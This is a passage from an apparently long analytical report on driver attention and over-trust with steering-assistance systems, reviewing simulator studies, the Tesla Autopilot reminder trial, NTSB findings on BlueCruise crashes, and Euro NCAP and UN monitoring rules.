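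Cai and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Pipkorn and colleagues with a very different result. Its participants looked at the road 75.4% of the time in manual driving but only 41.2% in automated driving. They had activities unrelated to driving, which probably explains much of the difference. Automation may greatly reduce how much drivers watch the road when they have something else to look at, but have little effect otherwise.

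### Glances on public roads

Drivers on public roads usually have something other than the road to look at. In *Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement*, 19 drivers recorded in Virginia looked away from the road longer when driving automation was active than when it was available but off. Reagan and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from the Boston trials of Pilot Assist.

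Drivers chose when to use the assistance, so the driving conditions in these comparisons also differed. Morando's *A Reference Model for Driver Attention in Automation* modelled drivers' glances in manual driving and with adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance on. Glances depended closely on the automation, and also on whether the driver was following another car and how light it was. Anderson and colleagues tried to allow for such differences by matching periods with the assistance on to similar periods with it off, for example at the same time of day.

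Crash records are a poor substitute for such recordings. IIHS compared police reports with data from safe-driving phone apps and found that drivers had been using their phones in the 30 seconds before 7% of single-vehicle crashes and 8% of two-vehicle crashes. Police had noted phone use in less than 1% of the same crashes. Police reports would therefore miss most cases of phone use by assisted drivers.

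### Whether inattention also causes reliance

If drivers look away more when the car is steering, the assistance may be causing the inattention, or drivers may be switching on lane centering because they already want to look away, for example to read a text message they have just received. The Utah results are consistent with the second explanation, since drivers did not text significantly more with automation on than on the control days without it.

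The Tokyo experiment with mental arithmetic avoids this problem because Wang and colleagues controlled both when drivers were distracted and what guidance they received. The table shows the average grip, as a percentage of each driver's maximum, and the average time to swerve into the next lane and back. The adaptive guidance weakened as the driver gripped harder.

| Guidance | Grip, attentive (%) | Grip, distracted (%) | Time, attentive (seconds) | Time, distracted (seconds) |
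|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.12 | 6.95 | 8.61 | 8.73 |
| Fixed | 6.75 | 6.31 | 8.44 | 8.09 |
| Adaptive | 6.70 | 7.12 | 8.12 | 8.29 |

With fixed guidance, distracted drivers gripped the wheel significantly more loosely than with adaptive guidance, and tended to grip it more loosely than with no guidance. They also tended to finish the manoeuvre sooner than attentive drivers using fixed guidance. If they were following the guidance, as Wang and colleagues believe, inattention can increase reliance on it.

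The evidence for this is thin. Distraction had no significant effect on grip overall, and with adaptive guidance, distracted drivers gripped slightly tighter on average than attentive ones. In the most relevant comparison, which used fixed guidance, attentive and distracted drivers differed by less than half a percentage point, while individual drivers typically differed from the average by almost four points.

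Wheel angles give some further support. In the first lane change, distraction reduced the average peak angle in manual steering from 30.4 degrees to 27.4. Distracted drivers reached 29.0 degrees with fixed guidance and 30.9 with adaptive guidance, close to the level of attentive manual steering. The guidance apparently made up for steering that distracted drivers would have omitted, much as the rehabilitation robot did for distracted stroke patients.

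Guidance did not fully offset the effects of distraction. At the end of the first lane change, distracted drivers were on average 43 centimetres from the lane centre without guidance, 36 with fixed guidance and 32 with adaptive guidance. At the end of the second, distraction made drivers less accurate and guidance had no significant effect.

Reliance and inattention could also reinforce each other, particularly with adaptive guidance of this kind. A driver whose mind wanders might relax their grip, the system would respond by steering more, and the driver would have even less reason to concentrate. The Tokyo drivers did not relax in this way, but they were keeping both hands on the wheel and swerving around cones every few seconds, so the result may not apply to an hour on a straight motorway.

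Mental arithmetic also leaves the eyes free, so the experiment provides little evidence about phone use. The truck experiment used a task that occupied the eyes, but there too the researchers controlled both the distraction and the assistance. Roozendaal and colleagues could have tested whether distracted drivers relied more on the system, but they recorded neither grip nor driver torque.

### Why less looking can be a benefit or a hazard

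Griffiths and Gillespie count the 29% fall in visual demand as a benefit, but a road-safety researcher would be alarmed to see drivers looking at the road 29% less. Both reactions are reasonable, because visual demand measures how much people feel they need to look to do the task, not how much they need to look to be safe from things they haven't anticipated.

In the blank-screen experiment, the road was out of sight for 43% of the time without guidance and 60% with it. Suppose that something appears on the road at a random moment. If each blank period lasts d seconds and each view lasts one second, the chance that it appears during a blank period is d/(d + 1). The driver then has to wait d/2 seconds on average for the next view. The average delay over all such events is therefore:

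$$\text{delay} = \frac{d}{d+1}\times\frac{d}{2} = \frac{d^2}{2(d+1)}$$

If key presses are evenly spaced, this gives about 0.16 seconds without guidance and 0.44 seconds with it. The extra 0.28 seconds is about 15 times the 18 milliseconds that guidance saved in the tone experiment. In that time, the car travels less than 2 metres at 15 miles per hour and would travel about 8.5 metres at 110 kilometres per hour, although nobody has shown that drivers would choose the same intervals at the higher speed.

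This delay matters only for events that the system cannot handle. The guidance made it easier for participants to follow the line, but it could not steer around cylinders, so they still had to watch for them. Similarly, lane centering reduces how much drivers need to look at the road to stay in the lane, but they still have to watch for a stopped vehicle or debris that the system may miss.

The same disagreement arises over response times. Griffiths and Gillespie took faster answers to the tones as a sign that guidance had freed attention. Researchers in Utah took faster responses to a vibrating device as a sign that drivers were paying less attention to the road. Both groups were measuring spare capacity, and one cannot tell from a faster response whether the driver needed that capacity for driving.

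In *On the Difference between Necessary and Unnecessary Glances*, Kircher, Kujala and Ahlström studied whether drivers look away at the right moments. On a real motorway, they let drivers choose when to block their own view, to measure how much attention the drivers had to spare. They argue that looking away for driving differs in kind from looking away for other purposes, and that neither is necessarily a sign of distraction. On this view, a long look at a phone on an empty road may do less harm than a short one beside a merging lorry, so total time with eyes off the road is a crude measure of danger.

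The Michigan participants timed their key presses poorly. Griffiths and Gillespie had suspected that people would save their key presses for the approach to each cylinder, but participants pressed no more often there than anywhere else.

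## Whether hands on the wheel keep drivers attentive

Some carmakers require drivers to hold the wheel, and some design the assistance so that drivers can still do part of the steering. The usual argument for both practices has two premises.

- A driver who does some of the steering stays engaged in driving.
- An engaged driver watches the road.
- A system that leaves the driver some of the steering is therefore safer than one that takes over all of it.

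"Engaged" can mean physically taking part or paying attention. A driver who steers is engaged in the first sense but may still be reading a text message, so steering may not be enough to make a driver engaged in the second sense. The argument works only if using the hands tends to make drivers pay attention, which experiments would have to test.

### The case for steering together

Designers of haptic guidance make the argument most fully. *Haptics based multi-level collaborative steering control for automated driving*, an account of research behind a product of the steering manufacturer JTEKT, begins with the paradox that the better the automation works, the less incentive the driver has to watch it. The account partly blames cars that stop assisting when the driver turns the wheel. The driver and the system never steer together in these cars, which gives the driver the impression that the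 car can replace them. Attention reminders do not guarantee continuous engagement either, because the car issues them only after the driver has stopped paying attention.

JTEKT's alternative is based on horse riding, with the steering wheel in place of the reins. A rider uses the reins to guide the horse, but the horse also looks where it is going and can avoid danger by itself. The controller lets the driver and the motor turn the wheel at the same time, adjusts how the motor responds to the driver, and moves the planned path towards the one the driver is steering. The driver can therefore take over without switching the assistance off.

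If holding the wheel keeps drivers attentive, nothing else has to make them pay attention. A driver who is checking a mirror when the car starts to turn the wrong way may feel the mistake through the wheel before seeing it. The driver can then correct it by pushing a little harder on the wheel they are already holding.

JTEKT's evidence is mostly about steering, though. Several drivers who tried the system in a real car worked with it smoothly and with less effort. The account does not report where they looked, and it assumes a link between override designs and inattention.

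The saving in effort is also a problem for the argument, because if steering keeps drivers attentive, a system that does most of the steering removes most of what keeps them attentive. In Huijsing's experiment at Delft, drivers still supplied about 30% of their usual torque in curves at the highest level of support, and some of them found the task boring. Advocates of shared steering need to say how much of the work the driver must keep, and the experiment suggests that 30% may not be enough.

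### Whether steering holds the driver's attention

Drivers seem to pay less attention when the car takes over. The UK government's *Understanding human factors in advanced driver assistance systems*, a review of 59 sources, reports lower attention and situation awareness with Level 2 systems than in manual driving. Because Level 2 systems control speed as well as steering, this comparison cannot establish that drivers pay less attention because they aren't steering. Strayer and colleagues, however, concluded from the test drives in Utah that drivers may attend to the road more with automation than without it.

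The Michigan experiment with the blank screen tested haptic guidance more directly, and its result is evidence against the argument that hands on the wheel keep drivers attentive. Griffiths and Gillespie's participants kept a hand on the wheel throughout, yet they chose to look at the road 29% less when the motor shared the steering.

Holding the wheel does not reliably keep drivers off their phones either. Volvo's Pilot Assist required hands on the wheel, but in the trials by Reagan and colleagues, one group of drivers was occupied with phones, food and similar distractions for about a third of the time they used it. Even drivers who did all the steering themselves were able to eat while driving.

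### Cooperative steering

Cooperative steering, which stays on when the driver steers within the lane, is the closest to haptic guidance of the production features researchers have studied. In November 2024, IIHS published a survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used partial automation. The Ford, Nissan and Infiniti owners had cooperative systems, and the General Motors and Tesla owners did not.

Each design included one brand with hands-free driving and one that required hands on the wheel. Otherwise, the survey might only have shown that owners of hands-free cars are more willing to let go of the wheel.

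The owners watched videos filmed from the driver's seat of a car of their own make, with the automation visibly on. In one, the road was clear. In another, the car overtook a pickup whose trailer was running along the lane line. In the most alarming one, the pickup and trailer weaved in and out of their lane before the car passed them. After each video, the owners said whether they would steer to one side of the lane and whether they would put one or both hands on the wheel.

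| Scenario | Owners with cooperative systems, compared with the others: would steer to one side | Would keep hands off the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| Clear road | 36% more likely | About the same |
| Trailer on the lane line | 26% more likely | 40% less likely |
| Weaving trailer | 29% more likely | 48% less likely |

The percentages are relative. For example, if 50% of owners without cooperative steering said they would keep their hands off the wheel, "40% less likely" would mean that 30% of owners with it said so.

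The survey recorded what owners said they would do after watching a video of a swerving trailer, and people in that position know what a sensible driver ought to answer. The pressure to give that answer applied to both sets of owners, so it does not explain the difference between them, but it does make it uncertain whether either set would act as they said on a motorway. The owners had also chosen their own cars. People who like to steer may be more inclined to buy a Nissan than a Tesla, in which case the design of the system would not be the cause of the difference.

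Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers become reluctant to intervene when they have to keep reactivating the system. The Tesla system stayed off until the driver switched it on again. The General Motors system could resume by itself only after the driver had returned to the centre of the lane and stopped steering, and there was sometimes a lag.

This explanation doesn't fit well with the finding that most owners believed their system stayed on while they steered, including those whose systems did not. A nuisance seems unlikely to discourage people who haven't noticed it. Mueller suggests that the influence may be implicit, and people can pick up a habit without being able to say why. But differences between the buyers of different brands would produce the same pattern.

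Even taken at face value, the answers support only part of the argument for shared steering. On the clear road, where drivers spend most of their time, owners of cooperative systems were no more inclined than the others to hold the wheel. They were more inclined to hold it when the video showed a hazard, but all the respondents had already seen the hazard because they were watching the video. The survey is therefore evidence that cooperative steering makes drivers readier to act on a danger they have noticed, but it doesn't show whether they would notice the danger while driving.

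### The Autopilot reminder trial

Enforcing a hands-on rule requires checking the driver's hands, which many cars do by measuring torque on the steering wheel. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) tracked how drivers responded to such checks over a month. The 14 participants, 12 of them men, were new to partial automation. Each borrowed a 2020 Tesla Model 3 after half an hour of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road.

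At the time, Autopilot used only a torque sensor to monitor whether the driver was attentive. The car had a driver-facing camera but did not use it for this purpose. When the sensor detected no torque for too long, the car issued reminders in stages.

1. A small grey icon of hands on a wheel appeared on the central screen with a written instruction and a flashing blue light, but no sound. This usually lasted up to 15 seconds.
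2. The icon turned red, the light flashed faster and the car sounded one short tone.
3. The car sounded two short tones.
4. The tone became continuous, the car slowed down, and the driver could not use Autopilot again for the rest of the drive.

The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and received 3,858 reminders, or about one every three miles. About 98% of the reminders stopped at the silent first stage, which lasted three seconds on average. Drivers usually ended a reminder by nudging the wheel, sometimes with a knee, but turning a dial on the wheel also worked.

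The table shows how the drivers changed. The rates and durations are estimates from statistical models that allow for differences between drivers.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated reminders per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage reminder (seconds) | 3.45 | 3.08 |
| Time for a driver with both hands off to touch the wheel (seconds) | 2.77 | 2.81 |
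| Reminders that began with a hand on the wheel (%) | 80 | 43 |
| Lockouts (number) | 9 | 1 |

Drivers triggered 26% more first-stage reminders per mile in the fourth week than in the first, but 64% fewer escalated ones. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the timing of the reminder sequence. They disengaged more often but for shorter periods, and ended the reminder before the car made a noise. After the reminder stopped, they also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

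Between the first week and the fourth, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel around first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points. The share of time they spent looking away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did the share spent eating, using a phone or doing other things unrelated to driving. In *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), IIHS president David Harkey says a car can train people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds", and that they will then do exactly that.

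Mueller and colleagues are only partly right that drivers learned to respond faster. Reminders became about 0.4 seconds shorter, but drivers whose hands were off the wheel took as long to put a hand back in week 4 as in week 1. The gain may have come from drivers who were already touching the wheel and had learned what kind of movement the sensor would register.

The first-stage reminder also had a side effect, because a written message takes drivers' eyes off the road for a few seconds while they read it. The share of time drivers spent looking at the road and mirrors fell from 77% before the reminder appeared to 56% while it was showing, and the share spent looking at the central screen rose from 12% to 32%.

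The escalating stages deterred most drivers from long lapses. Lockouts became rarer each week, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16, so the trend mostly reflects that driver's behavior. Three of the four drivers who were locked out tried to switch Autopilot back on during the same trip, which suggests that they missed or misunderstood the message.

The analysts coded video only from each reminder and the 10 seconds before and after it, so they cannot say how attentive drivers were for the rest of each trip. They also could not code the driver's gaze for about a third of the first-stage reminders, because of problems such as darkness and sunglasses. The drivers were also still getting used to an unfamiliar car. The trial is strong evidence that people adapt to a monitoring system, but weaker evidence of how inattentive they became overall.

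### Why wheel torque is a poor sign of attention

Of the first-stage reminders in which the analysts could see the driver's hands, 52% came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel. As far as these drivers could tell, they were following the rule. Eight of the nine lockouts with usable video also began with a hand on the wheel.

On a straight road the tyres barely pull on the wheel, and on a bend, lane centering can supply all the torque needed. A driver who is satisfied with the car's path therefore applies almost no torque, and the torque sensor gives the same reading as it would if the driver's seat were empty.

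The torque signal therefore weakens when the assistance works well and the driver goes along with it. A driver who keeps pulling against the system because they dislike the path it takes produces a strong reading. Four kinds of driver show how poorly torque can indicate attention.

| Driver | Watching the road | Torque on the wheel | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rests a light hand on the wheel and accepts the car's line | Yes | Almost none | Yes |
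| Holds the car a little to one side of the system's line | Yes | Steady | No |
| Reads a phone and nudges the wheel with a knee | No | Now and then | No |
| Reads a phone with both hands off the wheel | No | None | Yes |

The sensor gives the wrong result for the first and third drivers. It warns someone who is relying on the assistance as the manufacturer intended, and does not warn someone who is not looking at the road. Many of the early reminders in the Autopilot trial went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel, so those drivers may have learned that holding it made little difference and only nudging it registered. The steep fall in hand contact by week 4 is consistent with this, although growing trust in the car would also explain it.

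Some cars have capacitive sensors in the steering wheel rim, which detect a hand even when it isn't turning the wheel. These should prevent most of the mistaken reminders to hold the wheel, but they can't detect whether a driver with one hand on the wheel is watching the traffic or a film on a handheld screen.

### Hands-free driving with a camera

The obvious way to keep drivers' eyes on the road is to monitor their eyes. A carmaker that does this well might be able to let drivers take their hands off the wheel without making them less attentive. fka's *Level 2 hands-off* (2023) tests this idea at length. fka, an engineering company in Aachen, did the work in 2021 and 2022 with two German universities for VDA, the association of German carmakers.

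The project compared hands-on systems that monitor the driver's hands with hands-free systems that monitor the driver's gaze. It included a road trial around Munich using production hands-on cars and prototype hands-free cars, four simulator experiments in Germany and the United States, and a survey of experienced users.

fka found that drivers with the hands-free systems watched the road as much as those with the hands-on systems, or more. They did not take longer to intervene when the automation reached its limits. Nor did they seem more likely to misuse the system, provided that it monitored their gaze, or more confused about their role, provided that someone had explained it beforehand.

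The result on intervention times is surprising because a driver whose hands are in their lap has to move them further to reach the wheel. fka's explanation is that gaze monitoring keeps drivers involved enough to make up for the distance. For example, if a hands-free driver takes an extra half second to reach the wheel but, by looking ahead, notices the problem a full second sooner than a hands-on driver looking at the screen, the hands-free driver would start steering half a second earlier.

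VDA's members want to sell hands-free cars, so they had an interest in the answer. A more basic problem is that the two kinds of system differed in two ways. One let drivers take their hands off the wheel and monitored their eyes, while the other required hands on the wheel and didn't monitor their eyes. The comparison shows that a good camera can compensate for having hands off the wheel, but not that taking them off is harmless, because a car that monitored the eyes and also required a hand on the wheel might have done better than either.

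Newer studies also do not separate the effect of holding the wheel from that of gaze monitoring. Nkusi and colleagues' 2026 simulator experiment in Munich gave every driver a hands-free system, and the Autopilot trial, which Mueller and colleagues published in a journal in 2025, used only a hands-on system. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give two groups of drivers the same gaze monitoring and require only one group to hold the wheel.

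### What crash investigators found about camera monitoring

Driver-monitoring cameras also have limitations. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) examines two crashes, in San Antonio and Philadelphia, in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es using BlueCruise hit stationary cars. The crashes had several causes, but the driver-monitoring records illustrate these limitations.

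Ford's system started a countdown when the driver looked away and issued an alert after 5 seconds. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the central screen for a total of 4 seconds, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance at the road restarted the countdown, so the software classed him as attentive.

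A simple calculation shows how much inattention such a timer can let through. If a driver can look away for up to a seconds without an alert, and a look at the road lasting r seconds restarts the countdown, the largest share of time they can spend looking away is:

$$\frac{a}{a+r}$$

If a is just under 5 seconds and r is 0.2, the answer is about 96%. Few people would drive like that on purpose, but the Autopilot drivers had learned the timing of their car's reminders within weeks.

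The San Antonio driver had also received alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB concluded that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, but this appears to include the whole glance that caused the earlier alert, most of which must have come before that period. Counting only the time that the records place within the last 30 seconds gives at least 10 to 13 seconds, which is still a long time at 75 miles per hour. The alerts got him to look up, but he did not keep watching the road.

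In the Philadelphia crash, the system recorded the driver as looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds before impact. An image from two seconds before the crash shows her facing forward with a rectangular object in her left hand, apparently at the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB put another person in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held there. The system classed his gaze as directed at the windscreen every time. Its camera sits on the steering column and points at the driver's face, so its view does not include anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

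The driver's forearms were resting on the wheel, so a torque sensor might well not have triggered a warning either. BlueCruise measures wheel torque but uses it to monitor drivers only in hands-on mode.

NTSB nevertheless considers Ford's combination of camera and torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. In 2017 it urged six carmakers to find something better than torque, and it says one of them has still not responded acceptably. It now wants the regulator NHTSA to require monitoring that adds up short glances over a longer period, can distinguish a look at the road from a look at a phone in front of it, and warns drivers sooner.

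Even a perfect eye tracker would measure only where a driver is looking. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) that a driver can look at the road while thinking about something else. This is true, but a driver can do the same at least as easily with both hands on the wheel.

Crash data are of little help in judging the argument's conclusion that leaving drivers some of the steering makes them safer. In Motor1's *The IIHS Tells Us Which Driver Aids Actually Work*, Jessica Jermakian of IIHS says of adaptive cruise control and lane centering, "We don't see a benefit from that type of technology". Her remark covers hands-on and hands-free systems together and gives no reason to think that either design has prevented enough crashes to show up in the records.

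### What testers and regulators require

IIHS and Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, both reward carmakers for monitoring the driver and for allowing cooperative steering. A carmaker can still sell a car that they rate poorly.

The IIHS rating covers monitoring, attention reminders, emergency procedures, cooperative steering and whether the main safety features stay on, according to EVKX's *Level 2 vs Level 3*. Its test protocol dates from March 2024. IIHS engineers check how accurately the car tracks the eyes and head, and they hang a weight on the steering wheel to see whether the system registers it as a hand.

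Euro NCAP's *Assisted Driving* (2026) awards up to 25 points for driver monitoring. Only 5 of these are for detecting hands on the wheel, and a car that detects them only by torque on the wheel cannot earn those points. The other 20 are for detecting distraction, including phone use, and responding to it. A car can earn 4 of those 20 by locking the driver out of the assistance for the rest of the journey after three distractions within half an hour.

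Euro NCAP's companion protocol, *Safe Driving Driver Engagement* (2026), sets the detection rules. According to NTSB's summary of the October 2025 version, the car must detect a single look away of more than 3 seconds, and repeated looks away that add up to 10 seconds within a 30-second period. Only a look at the road lasting 2 seconds resets the timer. The San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would all have been too short to reset it.

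These rules still let drivers look away much of the time. If a 2-second look at the road clears the running total, a driver could alternate such looks with looks away of just under 3 seconds and spend 60% of the time not watching the road. While the car is assisting, Euro NCAP lets carmakers extend the 3 seconds to 4.5 in undemanding conditions, which raises the figure to 69%. Most people would hardly call that supervision, though it is well below the 96% possible with Ford's timer.

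Euro NCAP assigns another 25 points to what it calls driving collaboration, which is close to cooperative steering. Testers drive at 72 kilometres per hour and steer to one side within the lane, as if avoiding a pothole, with lane centering on and then off. They also steer partly into the next lane. A car earns 5 points if the driver needs no more than 2.5 newton metres of torque to override the system, or at most a third more torque than with the system off.

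To earn the remaining 20 points, a car needs an override torque below 5 newton metres and lane centering that keeps assisting throughout the pothole manoeuvre and resumes by itself after a partial or full lane change. A car that stopped centering whenever the driver steered, as IIHS found with Autopilot and Super Cruise, would not earn them.

Euro NCAP also caps a car's assistance score at its score for keeping the driver engaged, which covers its name, marketing and displays as well as monitoring and collaboration. A car that scores 90 for assistance and 60 for engagement has its assistance score cut to 60. A car also loses the driver-monitoring points in Euro NCAP's main safety rating unless it earns at least half the points for monitoring and half for collaboration. A car that monitors only wheel torque can't earn half the monitoring points.

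Carmakers must follow UN Regulation 171 in countries that apply it, including those of the European Union. The original version, *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), came into force in September 2024 and was written by UNECE, the United Nations commission that sets vehicle rules for Europe and many other countries. According to its introduction, the better a system is, the more likely drivers are to trust it and relax their supervision. The introduction says that cars will check for hands on the wheel, eyes on the road or both, warn a driver who disengages, and stop if the driver does not respond. It also acknowledges that current monitoring cannot directly detect a wandering mind.

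European Union law separately requires cars to have a system that monitors the driver's gaze and warns of distraction. The requirement has covered new models since 2024 and all new cars since July 2026, and it applies whether or not the car is helping to steer. The United States has no equivalent standard.

UNECE is moving away from hands-on rules for motorways. In June 2026 its members adopted further amendments to Regulation 171 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*, 2026). The amendments let cars start manoeuvres such as overtaking without the driver's confirmation, and they strengthen the rules on monitoring. According to ETSC, drivers may take their hands off the wheel for these manoeuvres on motorways but must keep them on elsewhere, and the car must check that they are looking ahead. Such amendments take effect unless enough countries object within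 six months of notification (European Commission, 2025), so these are unlikely to be in force before the end of 2026.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2026) reproduces the minutes of an earlier meeting, held in January, at which China's representative asked whether anyone had evaluated the safety of the earlier versions, and Norway's asked a similar question. The head of the drafting group replied that each round of amendments added new uses and was not meant to correct safety problems in the previous round. Norway welcomed the stronger monitoring but said that the extra hands-free driving might bring assistance too close to full automation. The chair said that safety data from any delegation would be welcome.

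## Over-trust: when reliance exceeds what the system can do

Drivers sometimes expect more of steering assistance than it can do, which researchers call over-trust. Lee and See describe trust as well calibrated when it matches the automation's capabilities.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) write in *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* that over-trust promotes misuse (relying on automation too much) and too little trust promotes disuse (using it too little). Both terms come from a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley. Complacency, a common form of misuse, is a failure to monitor the system. In a 2010 review of the experiments on complacency, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that it arises mainly when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not cure it.

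Like trust and reliance in general, over-trust and misuse can occur separately.

- A man drives hands-free on a mapped motorway with his hands in his lap, watching the traffic. He relies on the car for all the steering, but the car can do that job and he is supervising it. His trust is well calibrated.
- A woman believes that her car would brake for anything in its path, even a lorry parked on a motorway. She enjoys driving and seldom switches the assistance on. She relies on it very little, but she over-trusts it, and this could become dangerous on the first evening she is too tired to steer.
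- A man knows that his car can miss a stopped vehicle, but he reads a message anyway because the road looks empty. He is complacent, although he has no mistaken belief about the car.

A driver can also be right about one ability of a system and wrong about another. Someone who has watched lane centering handle thousands of bends has good reason to trust it on the next one, but those bends are not evidence about whether the car would stop for an obstacle.

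### Why experience calibrates trust poorly

A driver who has never seen the assistance fail may conclude that it hardly ever does, but it takes a very long run of good performance to justify this. Suppose that dangerous failures happen at random, at an average rate of r per hour. The chance of driving n hours without one is:

$$P(\text{no failure}) = e^{-rn}$$

The driver can exclude a failure rate at 95% confidence if it would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the driver cannot exclude:

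$$r = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 100 hours without a failure, a driver can rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.03 per hour, or one failure every 33 hours. Ruling out a rate of one failure per 1,000 hours would require about 3,000 hours without a failure, which would take more than eight years at an hour a day.

One of the drivers in the 2024 BlueCruise crashes had a car with 11,970 miles on its odometer. Even if BlueCruise had driven every mile at 60 mph without a failure, he would have had only 200 hours of evidence, which is too little to rule out an average of one failure every 67 hours.

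The formula also treats every hour as equally informative, which makes it too generous. According to the NTSB, Ford designed the adaptive cruise control in that car not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 65 mph. "Stationary" here means a vehicle that the sensors have never registered as moving. An owner whose car slows smoothly behind other traffic every day will learn that it brakes for vehicles. But those vehicles were moving when the sensors first detected them, so even hundreds of hours with the system may not include an encounter with a car that had already stopped.

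The owner's manual warned that adaptive cruise control was not a collision avoidance system but did not mention the 65 mph cut-off, so reading it would not have corrected the mistake.

Manufacturers can learn much more than any one driver. At 65 mph, the billion hands-free miles that Dnistran reports for BlueCruise amount to about 15 million hours, enough to estimate the rate of even rare failures if the manufacturer finds out about them. Ford learned of one of the 2024 crashes after two weeks, from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the other after a month, when investigators contacted the company.

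### What owners report

The most direct evidence of over-trust comes from an IIHS survey, *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* (Mueller, Cicchino and Calvanelli, 2023). In 2021, the researchers asked 604 American owners who regularly used partial automation, about 200 for each of three systems, whether they had ever felt comfortable letting the car drive itself without their supervision. None of the systems could safely do this, so anyone who said yes was over-trusting the car.

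The table gives the percentage who said yes, then the percentages who said they did certain things at least sometimes with the system on and with it off.

| Answer | Super Cruise | Autopilot | ProPILOT Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable letting the car drive unsupervised | 53 | 42 | 12 |
| Text, system on / off | 49 / 14 | 44 / 18 | 19 / 10 |
| Look away for more than a few seconds, on / off | 54 / 12 | 44 / 19 | 22 / 10 |
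| Watch videos, on / off | 5 / 4 | 20 / 8 | 9 / 4 |

Super Cruise was the only one of the three systems that allowed hands-free driving, and its users were the most comfortable leaving the car unsupervised. Hands-free driving cannot fully explain this, because Autopilot required hands on the wheel, yet the figure for its users was far closer to Super Cruise's than to ProPILOT Assist's.

A quarter of the Tesla owners were under 35, compared with 4% of the Super Cruise owners, and Mueller and colleagues warn that results from one brand's customers may not apply to another's. Two-thirds of the Tesla owners took part online, while nine in ten Super Cruise owners answered by telephone.

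Some of the answers are hard to believe. Six percent of Tesla owners said they at least sometimes slept while driving with the system off. A few people may have answered carelessly or as a joke, which would inflate the figures for rare behaviour most but could not produce figures as high as 53% and 42%. The survey also excluded owners who never or almost never used their system, which is a more serious limitation because these owners may trust it least. The results therefore describe regular users in 2021, before several changes to these systems.

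Interviews by Nordhoff and colleagues suggest how over-trust develops. Between February and June 2022, they spoke to 103 Tesla users for an average of well over an hour each. Most had both standard Autopilot, which they had used for an average of 27 months, and Full Self-Driving Beta, an unfinished system that also steered on city streets.

Users described becoming complacent with Autopilot over time. Some let their minds wander, and some hung weights on the steering wheel to get around the hands-on check. Twenty-two people described relying on Autopilot too much. Some came to trust it because it had worked well for so long, while others expected it to keep them safe in rain, at night, or when they were distracted or impaired.

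That expectation is dangerous because, in these conditions, drivers supervise badly or the car's cameras detect less. Fortune (2026) reports that NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy called such systems "primarily … convenience features rather than safety enhancements".

Nobody described over-relying on Full Self-Driving Beta. It made mistakes so often that 25 people said it increased their workload and 19 said it made driving more stressful. This fits the idea that drivers calibrate their trust well when failures are frequent and easy to see. But these users had also been using the beta for only eight months on average, and Tesla had warned them in writing that it might do the wrong thing at the worst time.

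The count of 22 does not measure how common over-reliance is among Tesla drivers. The interviewers asked people to describe their experience in their own words, so someone who did not mention over-reliance may still have relied on the system too much. The participants also may not represent Tesla drivers in general, because the researchers recruited them through online fan communities, and 91% were men and 30% were engineers.

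### Trust and distraction in a simulator

If over-trust makes driving more dangerous, people who trust automation more should watch the road less and miss more hazards. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Effects of automation trust in drivers’ visual distraction during automation* with 48 people in Dalian, China, aged 20 to 35, who had never used an automated vehicle.

Each participant spent half an hour in a simulator while the car drove itself along a monotonous motorway. A tablet in the middle of the steering wheel played either variety shows or news. Every 20 to 100 seconds, a picture of a pedestrian appeared at one side of the screen, and the participant had to brake within 2.1 seconds. The researchers split the participants into two groups of 24 by their scores on a 21-question trust scale.

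The high-trust group spent more time watching the videos, missed more pedestrians and found the drive less demanding. In the first ten minutes, they looked at the road ahead for an average of 253 seconds, compared with 348 in the low-trust group. This difference fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, although the paper calls it significant.

The gap in detecting pedestrians appeared with both kinds of video in the first ten minutes, only among people watching the news in the next ten, and with neither video in the last ten. The two groups' trust scores also differed less after the drive than before it. The more cautious drivers may have relaxed once they saw that the car was driving well, though groups chosen for their high and low scores tend to score closer together on a second test anyway.

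Zhang and colleagues did not assign participants to trust or distrust the car, so the experiment cannot show that trust caused the distraction. People who trust automation may simply be more relaxed in general, or fonder of television. The experiment also measured high trust rather than over-trust, because the researchers did not compare the trust scores with what the simulated car could do. Participants knew they had to brake for pedestrians themselves, so a mistaken belief that the car would brake is unlikely to explain why the high-trust group missed more pedestrians. Trusting the car to steer may have been enough to make them look at the screen.

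### The San Antonio crash

At 9:48 p.m. on February 24, 2024, a 44-year-old man was driving a Ford Mustang Mach-E east on Interstate 10 in San Antonio with BlueCruise in hands-free mode. The car was travelling at about 75 mph, 5 mph above the speed limit. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the centre lane ahead of him.

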